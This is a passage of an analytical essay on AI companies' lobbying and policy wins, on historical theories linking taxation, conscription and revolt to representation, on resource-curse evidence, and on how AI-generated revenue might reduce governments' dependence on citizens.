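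Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $725 billion in 2026. If half of that went on American equipment that qualifies for the deduction, and the companies had enough profit to use it, they would pay about $49 billion less tax in the first year, a benefit worth roughly $6.7 billion over time. Dividing that benefit by their lobbying budgets would produce a very high return, like the $220 per dollar from the 2004 tax holiday. It would be just as misleading, because the deduction is open to every industry, and Republicans had first introduced it in 2017 and promised for years to restore it. The AI boom made it far more valuable than expected.

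AI companies have won more support for data centres from the federal government than from voters. In its framework, the White House asks Congress to speed up permits so that AI companies can build their own power plants. But the framework leaves states in control of zoning, and much of the resistance is local, as November's votes against data centres showed. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permits and protect households from data centres' electricity costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The industry may get faster permits, but it will probably have to pay for more of the electricity grid.

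Nvidia's campaign to sell chips to China is the best example of a company changing a policy, and also of how little money such a change can bring in. The United States had blocked sales of Nvidia's more powerful chips to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy one of them, the H200. Many members of Congress and Anthropic opposed this, so the administration wasn't simply following a consensus. But it was also negotiating with China over trade, which gave it another reason to make a concession.

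Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. Leaders of both parties in the House now support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's closeness to Trump had helped win the export policy, and it has become a reason for Congress to reverse it.

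The companies got part of what they wanted on copyright. OpenAI asked the government to preserve AI developers' ability to train on copyrighted work. In its framework, the White House agrees that such training is lawful, but it leaves the question to the courts and asks Congress to stay out. This suits the companies if they expect to win in court. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, which goodwill in the White House did not prevent.

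### Rules that the companies supported

Large AI companies have also backed some of the rules that apply to them. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, and Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of the final version of New York's RAISE Act. In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk for xAI, signed an AI safety accord with Trump. Under it, the companies have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord left future regulation possible.

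These companies may accept oversight because they think their products are dangerous, or because they expect some rules and prefer ones they can live with. Or they may want rules that smaller rivals will find harder to bear. Suppose complying with a safety law costs $10 million a year. That is 0.015% of revenue for a company that brings in $68 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz makes this argument on behalf of the start-ups it invests in. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said something similar about conflicting state laws at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

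The argument fits some laws much better than others. Colorado's original law applied to many ordinary businesses that use AI. But California's SB 53 and Utah's failed bill reserve their heaviest duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so the $100 million company would escape them. A large developer that wanted to keep out small rivals would want a lower threshold. The companies have also disagreed with each other. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. If such rules mainly protected big companies from small ones, Meta would have had reason to support them.

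Companies tend to support rules that require what they already do, which is a simpler explanation and fits more of the evidence. Anthropic was publishing safety policies and test results before any state demanded them, so SB 53 requires little new from it and obliges its competitors to do the same. This can be good for the public, since a law prevents a company from quietly dropping a safeguard when competition gets tougher. The pattern also makes a company's endorsement most informative when the rule could hurt its business, for example by requiring an outside audit that could delay a profitable model. The September accord doesn't meet that standard because a company that fails an audit faces no legal penalty.

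### The cases compared

In this table, "weak" means a policy matched what companies wanted but had other likely causes. "Moderate" means drafts, timing or later decisions also suggest that the companies had influence. "Fairly strong" means other explanations account for less of the outcome. A dash means the companies did not get what they wanted.

| Case | What companies wanted | Outcome | Evidence that they caused it |
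|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Many wanted no state AI laws | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | – |
| Executive order and White House framework | Federal rules in place of state ones | Lawsuits and pressure on states, but no federal law | Moderate for the content, weak for the decision to act |
| FRONTIER Act | One national standard | Sponsor now wants to let stricter state laws stand | – |
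| California SB 1047 | Most wanted a veto | Veto, then a milder law | Moderate |
| New York RAISE Act | A veto or a weaker law | Ban on risky releases removed, fines cut by 90% | Moderate |
| Connecticut SB 5 | A veto | Governor signed it | – |
| EU high-risk duties | A two-year pause | Delay of 12 to 16 months | Weak to moderate |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Lighter rules | Fines of up to 3% of revenue since August 2026 | – |
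| Immediate deduction for equipment | Lower taxes on investment | Permanent, worth about $1.9 billion per $100 billion of servers | Weak |
| Data centres | Faster permits | Federal support, but over 40 local restrictions | Weak for the support |
| H200 sales to China | Nvidia wanted permission | Approved, but no deliveries by May 2026 and new limits likely | Fairly strong |
| Copyright | Freedom to train on protected work | White House agreed but left it to the courts | Weak |
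| September 2026 accord | Voluntary commitments | Six companies signed, with no legal penalties | Moderate |

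## Why states came to answer to their citizens

Companies that want favours from politicians have to compete with voters, who can remove those politicians from office. For most of history, ordinary people had no such power. Scholars have explained the change mainly by rulers' need for money and soldiers and their fear of revolt. If these explanations are right, people could lose some of their political influence when a government no longer needs their taxes, for example because it gets enough income from oil or AI.

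### Taxes in exchange for a say

In a fiscal bargain, citizens give the state taxes and compliance in exchange for representation and services. A king who needs money for a war can send soldiers to take it, but people will bury their coins, drive their cattle into the hills or stop trading, leaving less to take the next year. He may raise more by asking, but people will then want something in return.

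Bates and Lien (1985) modeled this idea in *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government*, with the rise of parliaments in Western Europe in mind. A government that adopts the policies taxpayers prefer may collect more tax, because they pay more willingly. How much it concedes to them depends on how easily they could move their wealth out of its reach.

Suppose a king taxes wealth at 10% and wants to fight a war that is worth £30 a year to him. A landowner and a wool merchant each have £1,000, so each pays £100 a year. If the war angers the landowner, he can hide £50 worth of grain, which costs the king £5 in tax. If it angers the merchant, he can ship £500 worth of wool abroad, which costs the king £50. The king can afford to ignore the landowner but not the merchant. In this simplified version, he gives way when

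t × m × W > v

where t is the tax rate, W is the taxpayer's wealth, m is the share of it that the taxpayer can move or hide, and v is what the policy is worth to the king. The more mobile the tax base, the more say its owners get.

The fiscal bargain resembles structural power because investors who threaten to leave a country today rely on the same reasoning. The bargain also favours some people much more than others. A peasant can't take his field with him, so he has little to bargain with. Bates and Lien therefore see their model as explaining the limits of democracy as well as its origins.

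Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) explains why a ruler might gain from having a parliament. Forcing everyone to pay taxes is expensive, so rulers depend on what she called quasi-voluntary compliance. People choose to pay if they believe that the ruler will keep his promises and that others are paying too, though they know he may punish them if they cheat. A parliament can strengthen both beliefs, because its members can check how the ruler spends the money and agree to a tax on behalf of everyone they represent. By the eighteenth century, the British state, whose parliament controlled taxation, was collecting a larger share of national income in tax than the French monarchy was.

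Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) explained why the bargain varied across Europe. As wars became more expensive, every ruler had to find the means to fight them. In the Dutch Republic, where there was a lot of trade, the state depended on merchants for taxes and loans, and the merchants kept much of the power. In Russia, where there was little trade, the tsars relied on landlords who forced peasants to pay and serve, and no strong parliament emerged.

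The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis objects that such accounts make taxation sound too much like a contract. She argues that England's parliament grew strong because the crown was powerful enough to make nobles attend and pay. Where nobles escaped taxation, they had less reason to take part. Her account still links taxes to representation, but it attributes the link to royal power. A weak king whose subjects can easily avoid him may end up with neither revenue nor a parliament. Bargaining over taxes seems to require a state strong enough to demand them and taxpayers strong enough to make collection difficult.

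### Armies drawn from the people

Rulers who need soldiers may have to offer something to people who have no wealth to tax. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that societies tend to be more equal when a larger share of their people serve in the armed forces. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, and a few years later campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". In 1918, Britain gave the vote to all men over 21, and to men of 19 who had served in the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 19-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

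Many states have raised large armies without giving their soldiers political rights. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and had no national parliament until 1906. Black Americans fought in both world wars, and those from the South came home to states that still kept most of them from voting. A government that can punish people for refusing to serve can get their service without offering anything in return. The need for soldiers probably does most to expand political rights when those soldiers are organised enough to make demands, or when the government fears that unwilling troops will fight badly.

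The era of mass armies was also fairly short. In a 2014 study of 13 great powers since 1600, Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century because trains could move and supply them. In the late twentieth century, accurate long-range weapons made mass armies less useful. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and France ended compulsory service in 2001, yet citizens of both countries kept the right to vote.

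This is evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' claim that states have stayed aligned with people's interests only because they needed people. A right can outlast the need that helped to create it, at least for a few decades. However, both governments had lost only one reason to answer to their citizens, whose taxes and work they still needed.

### The threat of revolt

The poor can also threaten a government by rising against it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that a rich elite gives the poor the vote, even though they will use it to tax the rich, because this makes its promise to share wealth more believable. The elite could calm a revolt with money instead, but the poor know it could stop paying once the revolt ended, whereas the vote is harder to take back.

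In their model, the poor are a majority and can overthrow the elite in some years but not in others. Let N be a poor person's yearly income if the elite shares nothing, D the income in a democracy, where the poor set taxes, and R the income after a revolution, which destroys part of the economy. The chance that the poor are able to revolt in any given year is q. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how much they value next year's income compared with this year's. If R lies between N and D, and one year's payment is not enough to prevent a revolution, the elite extends the vote when

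q < 1 − (D − R) / (β × (D − N))

For example, suppose a country has 80 poor people who earn £50 a year each and 20 rich people who earn £300 each. Average income is £100. The highest practical tax is 30%, because above that people switch to work that the state can't tax. If the state takes 30% from everyone and shares it equally, a poor person keeps £35 and receives £30, so D is £65. A revolution destroys 52% of the economy and the 80 poor people share the rest, so R is £60. If β is 0.9, the threshold is 1 − 5/13.5, or about 63%.

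The table shows what each option is worth to a poor person in a year when revolt is possible, expressed as a steady yearly income.

| Option | Revolt possible in 30% of years | Revolt possible in 80% of years |
|---|---|---|
| The elite shares nothing | £50 | £50 |
| The elite pays only when revolt is possible | £55.60 | £62.30 |
| Revolution | £60 | £60 |
| Democracy | £65 | £65 |

People who are always ready to revolt may be less likely to win the vote than people who rarely get the chance. If the poor can revolt in 80% of years, they expect the elite's payments to continue, so the elite can keep power by paying them. If they can revolt in only 30% of years, they expect the payments to stop soon, so they prefer a revolution to anything except the vote.

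Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain the difference between Britain and Germany. Britain's labour movement was weak, but its parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, each time after unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister, said the purpose of the 1832 reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe, but its rulers created a welfare state while keeping control of the government. They gave it up only in 1919, after military defeat brought the country close to revolution.

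Britain fits the model less well than it seems to. The 1832 reform raised the electorate to 813,000 and left the other 23 million people without a vote. Most of the new voters were middle-class, whereas the model is about giving power to the poor. The 1867 reform fits better because it came a year after riots in London's Hyde Park and made workers the majority of voters in every urban constituency.

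Statistical evidence also suggests that unrest increased support for reform. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) studied the Swing riots, in which English farm workers smashed threshing machines and burned hayricks in 1830 and 1831. Across 244 constituencies, they found that those with more riots within 10 kilometres were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. Fear is a plausible reason, although the riots may also have convinced some voters that the poor had a good case.

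Elites may have had other motives for extending the vote. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that many of Britain's existing voters wanted more people to vote because politicians would then have to spend on things that benefited everyone, such as clean water, instead of favours for a few. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition between parties also played a part, especially in giving women the vote.

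Their assumption that nobody can take the vote away is also too strong. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, removed 2.8 million of them from the rolls in 1850 and had a coup the following year. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson allow for coups and conclude that democracy is less secure in very unequal societies, where the rich have more to gain from ending it. The poor may therefore need some power of their own to keep the vote as well as to win it.

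### States that live on rents

If rulers listened to people because they needed their taxes, a ruler with another source of money should be able to listen less. The economist Hussein Mahdavy made this argument about Iran in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed it in *The Rentier State* (1987), their edited book on the Arab oil producers. Ross explains in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that Beblawi counted a country as a rentier state only if its rents came from abroad, went straight to the government, and were produced with the help of only a few people. Most people in such a state only spend the money or help distribute it.

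Luciani distinguished "production states", which have to tax a working economy, from "allocation states", which receive money from abroad and decide who gets it. A group that dislikes a production state's policy can demand a change in return for its taxes. In an allocation state, people may do better by seeking a larger share of the money than by demanding a different form of government.

Oil ended a fiscal bargain in Kuwait. Before that, the ruling family depended on taxes from pearl merchants, who could leave by sea. When the ruler raised taxes in about 1910, several leading merchants moved to Bahrain, and he gave in to persuade them to return. After oil exports began in 1946, the family no longer needed the merchants' money. The political scientist Jill Crystal, whose work Ross cites, found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants.

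In Jordan, by contrast, foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s, and pressure for representation grew. After riots over price rises in 1989, the king held the first general election in more than 20 years. But people may have been angry about falling incomes, not about taxes. Ross also quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation had ever led to demands for democracy in the region. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, but the rebels wanted lower taxes rather than a parliament.

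Oil money can also protect a government in ways unrelated to taxes. It can pay for public jobs and favours that keep people quiet, or for a larger police force. An economy based on oil may also create fewer of the skilled jobs and independent organisations that democratic movements draw support from. Ross found limited evidence for each of these effects. If the police matter most, a government could become less accountable even while collecting as much tax as before.

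### Does oil keep countries undemocratic?

Ross published the first large statistical test in 2001. He used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, measured oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of GDP, and scored democracy from 0 to 10. He allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. A country as dependent on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria would lose about 1.5 points on the democracy scale because of oil. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and brings governments less money.

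The effect was also larger in poorer countries. For a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year, Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points within five years if income is $800 per person, and 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

One weakness of comparing countries is that Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Bad government may also cause dependence on oil, rather than the reverse. A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries, so oil exports from even modest fields will make up a large share of its economy.

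*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) avoided some of these problems by comparing each country with itself over time, using data that went back as far as 1800. If oil hinders democracy, a rise in a country's oil income should leave it less democratic than it would otherwise have been. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries Haber and Menaldo looked at first, eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, 19 tended to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. They also tested up to 163 countries together and again found no sign that oil hindered democracy.

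Ross's own article contained an early hint of this in a footnote. When he compared each country only with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that Haber and Menaldo had combined two periods that should be separated. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced companies to accept new contracts, and by one estimate governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Under the theory, rulers become less accountable when they receive rents, so oil should have had little effect on accountability in a country where Exxon or BP received most of them.

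Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's data and method but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They found clear evidence that oil hindered democracy after that point, but no strong evidence that it did before. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of producers with at least $500 of oil income per person.

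They also criticised the study of 53 countries for having no comparison group. Many oil producers became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratised much more, so oil is unlikely to have made the producers more democratic.

This is a good answer to Haber and Menaldo, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The size of the effect depends heavily on when the second period begins. With a break in 1980, an increase of $2,618 in yearly oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. With a break in 1984, the same increase lowers the score by 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross also admit they can't prove nationalisation caused the change. Many of the largest producers are neighbours in the Persian Gulf, so something else these monarchies share could explain part of the result, although the analysis accounts for the spread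 of democracy within regions.

Oil also explains only a small part of how democratic a country is. Andersen and Ross estimate that it accounts for about 3% of the variation in democracy among oil producers after 1984.

### Why Norway differs from the Gulf states

When Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969, it already had strong courts, political parties and unions. Its parliament had controlled who governed since 1884, and women had been able to vote since 1913. Citizens could therefore insist on a say in how the money was used. The state puts its oil income into a fund and, under a rule it adopted in 2001, aims to spend only the fund's expected yearly return. Ordinary taxes pay for most public spending, so the government still depends on its people.

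In the Gulf, oil money arrived before citizens had strong institutions to control it. Ruling families used it to provide jobs, housing and free services, usually without charging income tax. Foreigners also do most of the work. In Qatar, only about one resident in ten is a citizen, so the state needs neither taxes nor much labour from its own people. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for most of the years since 1963, but the emir suspended it in 2024.

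Norway was also less dependent on oil. According to Ross, fuel exports were worth 13% of its GDP in 1995, compared with 34% in Saudi Arabia and 46% in Kuwait. It is therefore hard to tell how much Norway's older institutions protected it and how much its other sources of income did.

*The “Resource Curse”* (Clase, 2026) describes a mathematical model by Nusrat Molla, Simon Levin and Elke Weber in which places end up with either a varied economy and strong institutions or a narrow economy and weak ones. Places with more education and stronger social ties before they start extracting resources are much more likely to reach the first outcome. But a shock, such as a fall in commodity prices, can push a place from the first outcome into the second, and it may not recover after the shock passes. The model shows how a country could become trapped this way, but it doesn't estimate how often that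 happens.

### What people do when a state starts to tax them

Experiments can test a smaller part of the fiscal bargain, the claim that people demand more from a government that taxes them. The best evidence comes from Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where almost nobody had paid property tax. In 2016 the provincial government started a tax campaign and randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods to visit first. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, compared the neighbourhoods visited first with the rest.

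Collectors went from door to door, wrote a tax number on the wall of each house and asked the owner to pay on the spot. In neighbourhoods they did not visit, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry. In the visited neighbourhoods 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere.

The government also held public meetings about taxes and spending, and invited people to leave written assessments of its work in a box in the city centre. People in the visited neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a meeting or submit an assessment, an increase of 31%. The average participant gave up time and bus fares worth about a day's household income to do so. The difference was still there an average of eight months after the collectors' visit.

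People who had paid were no more likely to take part than people who had not. This counts against the idea that people demand more because they want something back for what they have already paid. Many of those who came to the meetings wanted better roads or a more responsive government before they would pay. One complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" This resembles the bargaining Bates and Lien describe. But the visits also made people think the government was more capable, which could have made taking part seem more worthwhile.

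The experiment measured what people demanded but not whether they got it. It also combined a request for tax with an official visit and a number on the wall, so it can't show what a visit without a tax would have done. ICTD, a research centre on taxation in poorer countries, notes that 75% of those at the meetings were men. A tax can give a say mainly to people who already have more power at home and in public. ICTD also notes that people may react less to taxes they don't see, such as those included in shop prices.

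Laura Paler tested a similar idea in Indonesia with 1,863 people. Her experiment, described in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), was part of a public information campaign. It compared how people respond to taxes and to windfalls, such as income from natural resources, and varied the information they received. According to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, she found that people are more willing to monitor and punish a government when they pay taxes. Another team later checked the analysis using her data and code, and reproduced seven of the eight claims it examined, according to FORRT's entry on the paper. This makes a mistake in the calculations less likely, but only a new experiment could show whether people elsewhere would react the same way.

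People may care more about whether they regard public money as theirs than about where it comes from. Alvarado and colleagues (2024) tested this in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies. They described a budget of the same size as coming from either local taxes or mining fees, and tried to strengthen people's sense of owning it. This was easier with taxes. But many people hardly knew they paid tax, which made them less likely to feel the money was theirs. A government that wanted less scrutiny could therefore keep its taxes but make them harder to notice.

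Giving citizens more say over public budgets does not always lead them to pay more tax. In Sierra Leone, researchers let citizens discuss local budgets in meetings held by mobile phone. The International Growth Centre's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?* reports that tax payments rose only among supporters of the party in power, even though opponents also had a say.

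### Can rents undo an existing democracy?

There is stronger evidence that rents help undemocratic rulers stay in power than that they bring down democracies. Andersen and Ross note that, in other studies, oil income has no average effect on democracies. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, likewise found that windfalls did not change the political system of democracies, while autocracies tended to become more autocratic.

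In 1995 Botswana relied on mineral exports more than any other country in Ross's data, mainly because of its diamonds, yet it has held competitive elections since independence in 1966. The party that had governed since then lost the 2024 election and gave up power. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and it still has contested elections. But Alaskans live under a federal constitution that their state government can't change.

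Venezuela is harder to interpret. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* points out that oil revenue arguably sustained the country's decades of democracy after 1958, because parties could share the income and had less reason to fight over taxes. Later, Hugo Chávez used the same income to build support while he took control of the courts and the national oil company. Venezuela had oil revenue both when democracy survived and when it failed, so oil alone can't explain either outcome. It may instead have made whoever controlled the government more secure.

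Money can also make a democracy work less well without ending it. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues (2013) studied Brazilian towns whose federal grants jumped when their population passed certain thresholds. Towns just above a threshold had more corruption than those just below, and the candidates who ran against their mayors were less educated. Voters could still remove a bad mayor, but they had a worse choice of replacements. A democracy score could easily miss such a decline.

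The national studies also include few democracies that could do without their citizens' taxes. Norway could spend much more of its oil money but has chosen to keep taxing, and the United States and Canada have large economies outside oil. No large, rich democracy has yet stopped needing most of its people's taxes and work, so there is no direct evidence of how well voters could defend their rights if one did.

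## Citizens' leverage when AI earns the revenue

From October 2025 to July 2026, the US federal government got 87% of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, most of which come out of people's pay. If AI took over much of that paid work, the government would need to get money elsewhere, most likely from the companies that own the AI. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies that get their income from AI would lose their reason to invest in ordinary people. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

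### From the first job to the state budget

Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior analyst's work faster and better for $10,000 a year. In their scenario, most companies respond by hiring fewer juniors. Later systems do the work of managers, and a few firms end up with no human staff at all. They call this last stage speculative and say that regulation, unions and sceptical investors could slow the whole process.

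Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and because they can remove a government by voting or rebelling. A technology company offers programmers free meals and laundry because it would struggle to replace them, and a government builds schools partly because educated people pay more tax. Once AI brings in the money, that spending no longer pays for itself. Parents may still want a human teacher for their children, but in Drago and Laine's view, a state that doesn't need the pupils' future taxes has little incentive to pay for one. Competition between countries also makes it harder for a state to support people, because one that taxes its AI companies to give everyone an income could fall behind one that lets its companies reinvest the money.

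Governments have had other reasons to build schools. Agustina Paglayan (2022) found that rulers often expanded primary education after civil wars to teach children obedience. A state funded by AI profits might therefore keep its schools open and change what they teach.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument that states need more than money from their citizens. People also serve in the police and army, and they write, interpret and enforce the law. If AI did all this, a government would have less to lose by ignoring its people or taking away their rights. Handing out the profits from AI would give people an income, but it would not restore the balance, because depending on the state for that income would give the state leverage over them.

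People can live very differently under governments that don't need their taxes. From 1995 to 2014, the oil states of Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think autocrats with oil money build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a state with AI surveillance and armed drones.

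### How far AI resembles oil

A few companies could pay most of the tax on AI, as a few oil companies do in the Gulf, and they would need few workers. Anthropic's annualised revenue is already almost $13 million per employee.

Governments would find it harder to control the source of AI revenue than the source of oil revenue. When oil states nationalised their industries in the 1970s, the oil stayed in the ground and kept its value. A government that seized an AI company would get a model that rivals might overtake within months, and engineers who could resign. Profits are also easier to move than oil. A company can assign its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay that subsidiary to use it, although it can't move a data centre once it has built one.

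AI companies also depend on other people in ways that oil producers don't. They need a steady supply of chips, most of which are made in Taiwan, and a lot of electricity. Above all, they need customers. Kuwait sells most of its oil to foreigners, so its income doesn't depend on what Kuwaitis earn. AI companies sell largely to businesses, many of which sell to households. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of American GDP. If wages collapsed, many of those businesses would lose their customers and stop paying for AI.

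Drago and Laine answer that governments and rich owners could become the customers and order weapons or a Mars colony instead of café meals. That might work eventually, but AI companies would first have to survive a deep slump, so they have a commercial reason to support some payments to the public. These payments would keep people spending without giving them any say in government.

Most countries have no leading AI company, and for them AI is more like imported oil. If a Portuguese firm replaces its accountants with an American AI system, Portugal loses the tax on their wages and much of the profit goes to the United States. The Portuguese government would still need its citizens' taxes but would have less to collect. Philip Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would also end the main way poor countries catch up, which is by importing machinery and know-how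 that make their cheap labour more productive.

In the few countries that do collect the profits, Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken citizens more than oil has. An oil state still needs soldiers and civil servants, and it has to prepare for the day the oil runs out. AI won't run out, and it could eventually do the soldiers' and civil servants' jobs.

### What happens to federal revenue if half of wages become profit

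Suppose half of all American wages disappear and AI companies' taxable profit rises by the same amount. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) gives federal receipts for the first ten months of fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025.

Much of this money comes from wages. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows that withheld taxes, most of which employers deduct from pay, made up 79% of income and payroll taxes from October to April. Applying that share to the ten-month total gives about $3.06 trillion, of which $1.52 trillion is payroll taxes and $1.54 trillion is income tax. Halving wages would therefore cost the government about $1.53 trillion over those ten months.

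The new profit can be estimated from payroll taxes. The basic payroll tax rate is 15.3%, but high earners pay less on part of their income. If the average is 14%, payroll taxes of $1.52 trillion imply wages of about $11 trillion. Half of that, $5.5 trillion, would become profit and bring in $1.16 trillion at the corporate tax rate of 21%. Companies often pay less than the full rate because of deductions, so the table also shows the revenue at 10%. Its amounts are in billions of dollars for ten months.

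| Source | Actual | Half of wages become profit, taxed at 21% | Same, but the government collects 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | 2,369 (53%) | 1,599 (39%) | 1,599 (46%) |
| Payroll taxes | 1,523 (34%) | 762 (19%) | 762 (22%) |
| Corporate income tax | 293 (7%) | 1,448 (35%) | 843 (24%) |
| Other | 300 (7%) | 300 (7%) | 300 (9%) |
| Total | 4,485 | 4,109 | 3,504 |

Total revenue falls by 8% at the full corporate rate and by 22% at the lower one, because the government collects about 28 cents on a dollar of wages but at most 21 cents on a dollar of corporate profit.

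These figures assume that workers at every pay level lose the same share of their wages, that all the new profit is taxable in the United States, and that the economy neither grows nor shrinks. If AI replaced mainly well-paid programmers and lawyers, income tax would fall further. If competition forced AI companies to cut their prices, they would make much less profit. The government could also tax shareholders on their dividends and gains, but many shares belong to pension funds, charities and foreigners. If a quarter of the remaining 79 cents went to people who paid 20% tax on it, the government would get another 4 cents, which would still leave it short. Growth could make up the difference. If all receipts rose in proportion to the economy, it would take 9% growth to restore the lost revenue at the full rate, and 28% at the lower one.

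Even if revenue recovered, it would come from far fewer taxpayers. Suppose that five companies earned four-fifths of the new profit in equal shares. At the full rate they would pay $924 billion in tax on it, more than a fifth of all federal revenue. In the Bates and Lien model, a taxpayer's bargaining power depends on how much revenue the government would lose if the taxpayer left. A company that could shift 30% of its share of this profit abroad would put $55 billion of revenue at risk, so the government might grant it any favour that cost less. A nurse who pays $15,000 a year in tax would have to persuade about 3.7 million people who pay the same amount to leave the country with her to make the same threat.

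Having so few taxpayers would help the government in some ways. Auditing five companies is easier than auditing 150 million households, and the companies can't easily hide a data centre. As the Pentagon showed with Anthropic, the government can also punish one supplier while it buys from others. The companies would have the most leverage if they all resisted the same tax.

So far, AI has not made the government depend more on corporate taxes. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that corporate tax receipts fell by 24% in the first nine months of the fiscal year, even as investment in AI surged. Part of the fall is probably because companies can deduct the cost of new equipment immediately. While that deduction lasts, AI companies can grow very rich without replacing workers as the state's main source of revenue.

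### Strikes, soldiers and protest

A strike works when an employer can't do without the strikers. In October 2024, American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years. They later secured a contract that restricts automation. Air traffic controllers also went on strike in 1981, but President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them and kept many planes flying with supervisors and military staff. AI would make many office workers as replaceable as the controllers were. Electricians who maintain data centres would keep their leverage for longer, but they might use it to raise their own pay instead of defending other people's rights.

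Soldiers and police have leverage because a ruler needs them to carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this limits a government. If it mistreats the security forces, or the people they come from, too badly, they may overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces did not shoot. A month later, the Berlin Wall was open. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and in early June the army killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

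Refusing a ruler's orders works only if enough people refuse, and automation reduces the number of people he needs to carry them out. Suppose a ruler needs 10,000 police officers to crush a protest and a fifth of them would refuse. He is 2,000 officers short, and their refusal may encourage others. If 100 people operating drones and surveillance systems could do the same job, he could choose the 100 most loyal of the 10,000.

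Developers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders, but the government might regard this as a fault. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court accepted the fear that Claude might refuse during an operation as a reason to exclude it. A government that wants obedience can buy from a company whose systems don't refuse.

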